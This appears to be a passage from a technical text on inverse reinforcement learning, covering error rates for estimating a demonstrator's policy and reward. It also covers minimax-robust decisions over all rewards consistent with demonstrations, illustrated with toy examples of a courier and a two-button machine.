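If a fixed number of parameters can describe the policy, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps, and more slowly if successive steps are strongly correlated. If the policy is only known to vary smoothly with a continuous state, the squared error falls as N^(−2m/(2m + d)), where d is the number of dimensions and m is the degree of smoothness. With m = 2, halving the squared error takes about 4 times as much data in 4 dimensions and 64 times as much in 20. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this rate, even if the observer knows which shaping term to use, so the slow rate comes from estimating the policy and not from the ambiguity of the reward.

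The error is an average over the demonstrator's steps. If the demonstrator takes an action once in 1,000 steps, an error of 3 in that action's reward adds only 0.009 to the average squared error. The upper bounds also assume that every action has some minimum probability, which excludes hard constraints.

In their paper on fast rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study problems with a fixed number of steps and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their earlier error bound for constrained problems shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. Here they bound two errors, and both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of complete trajectories. The first error is the amount by which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learned policy's exceeds the lowest divergence that any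 reward in the class could achieve. The second is the squared error in the feature weights, with each direction counted according to how strongly it affects behavior. They also prove that no method can do essentially better on the second error when the environment is deterministic and some reward in the class is correct.

At the courier's junction, the estimated gap has variance β²/(N p(1 − p)), and that weighting gives the gap a weight of p(1 − p)/β, so their product is β/N for any p. At β = 1 and N = 1,000, the weighted squared error is about 0.001 whether the gap is 0 or 5, although the standard error of the estimate is about six times larger when the gap is 5.

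When no reward in the class is correct, the estimate converges just as quickly to the reward in the class whose policy best imitates the demonstrator. If an observer overlooks a budget but includes the cost it limits among the features, that reward is r − ξc, and more trajectories only make the observer more confident in it.

### Decisions that allow for every fitting reward

Since the data often leave many rewards open, an observer may do better to choose a decision than to choose a reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to list every reward that fits the evidence, define how much a decision x would lose if a given reward r were the true one, and pick the decision whose largest possible loss is smallest:

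choose x to minimize the maximum of L(r, x) over all fitting rewards r

They call the value of this minimum the uninformativeness of the evidence for the decision. The same demonstrations can be more informative for some decisions than for others. Suppose the true reward in the two-button machine is that of the place agent, that of the button agent or some mixture of the two. On the original machine, all these rewards favor "go to B", so the uninformativeness is zero. After the swap, the place agent's reward favors "go to A" by 0.5 per press and the button agent's favors "go to B" by 0.5. The robust choice is to press each button half the time, which loses at most 0.25 per press, while always pressing the same button could lose 0.5.

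The most robust reward to report is the center of the set of rewards that fit the evidence. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this center may lie outside the set, in which case the most robust choice doesn't fit the evidence. This can't happen with ordinary distances when the demonstrator is entropy-regularized with a known temperature, because any average of two rewards that fit also fits. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles a narrower task, estimating how strongly the demonstrator would prefer one policy to another, and has guarantees on how much data and computation it needs.

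Robust choices can be very cautious about actions that nobody has observed. Suppose a robot could gain 1 by using a road the courier never takes, and the record is consistent with any penalty from 0 to 10. The robust choice is to use the road 10 percent of the time. Compared with the best choice for the true penalty, this could lose up to 0.9, almost as much as never using the road. As the largest possible penalty grows, the robust choice approaches treating the road as forbidden.

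The guarantee also depends on the true reward being among those considered, so an observer who doubts the demonstrator model has to consider more rewards. Suppose the shortcut past the school is worth 2 to the courier, who takes it 75 percent of the time. A robot gains 1 from the same shortcut and should respect whatever penalty explains the courier's behavior. If the temperature β is known to be 1, the penalty is 0.90 and the robot should always take the shortcut. If β could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.82, the penalty could be anywhere from 0 to 1.45. The robust choice is then to take the shortcut 69 percent of the time, with a possible loss of 0.31 per trip that is due entirely to not knowing β.
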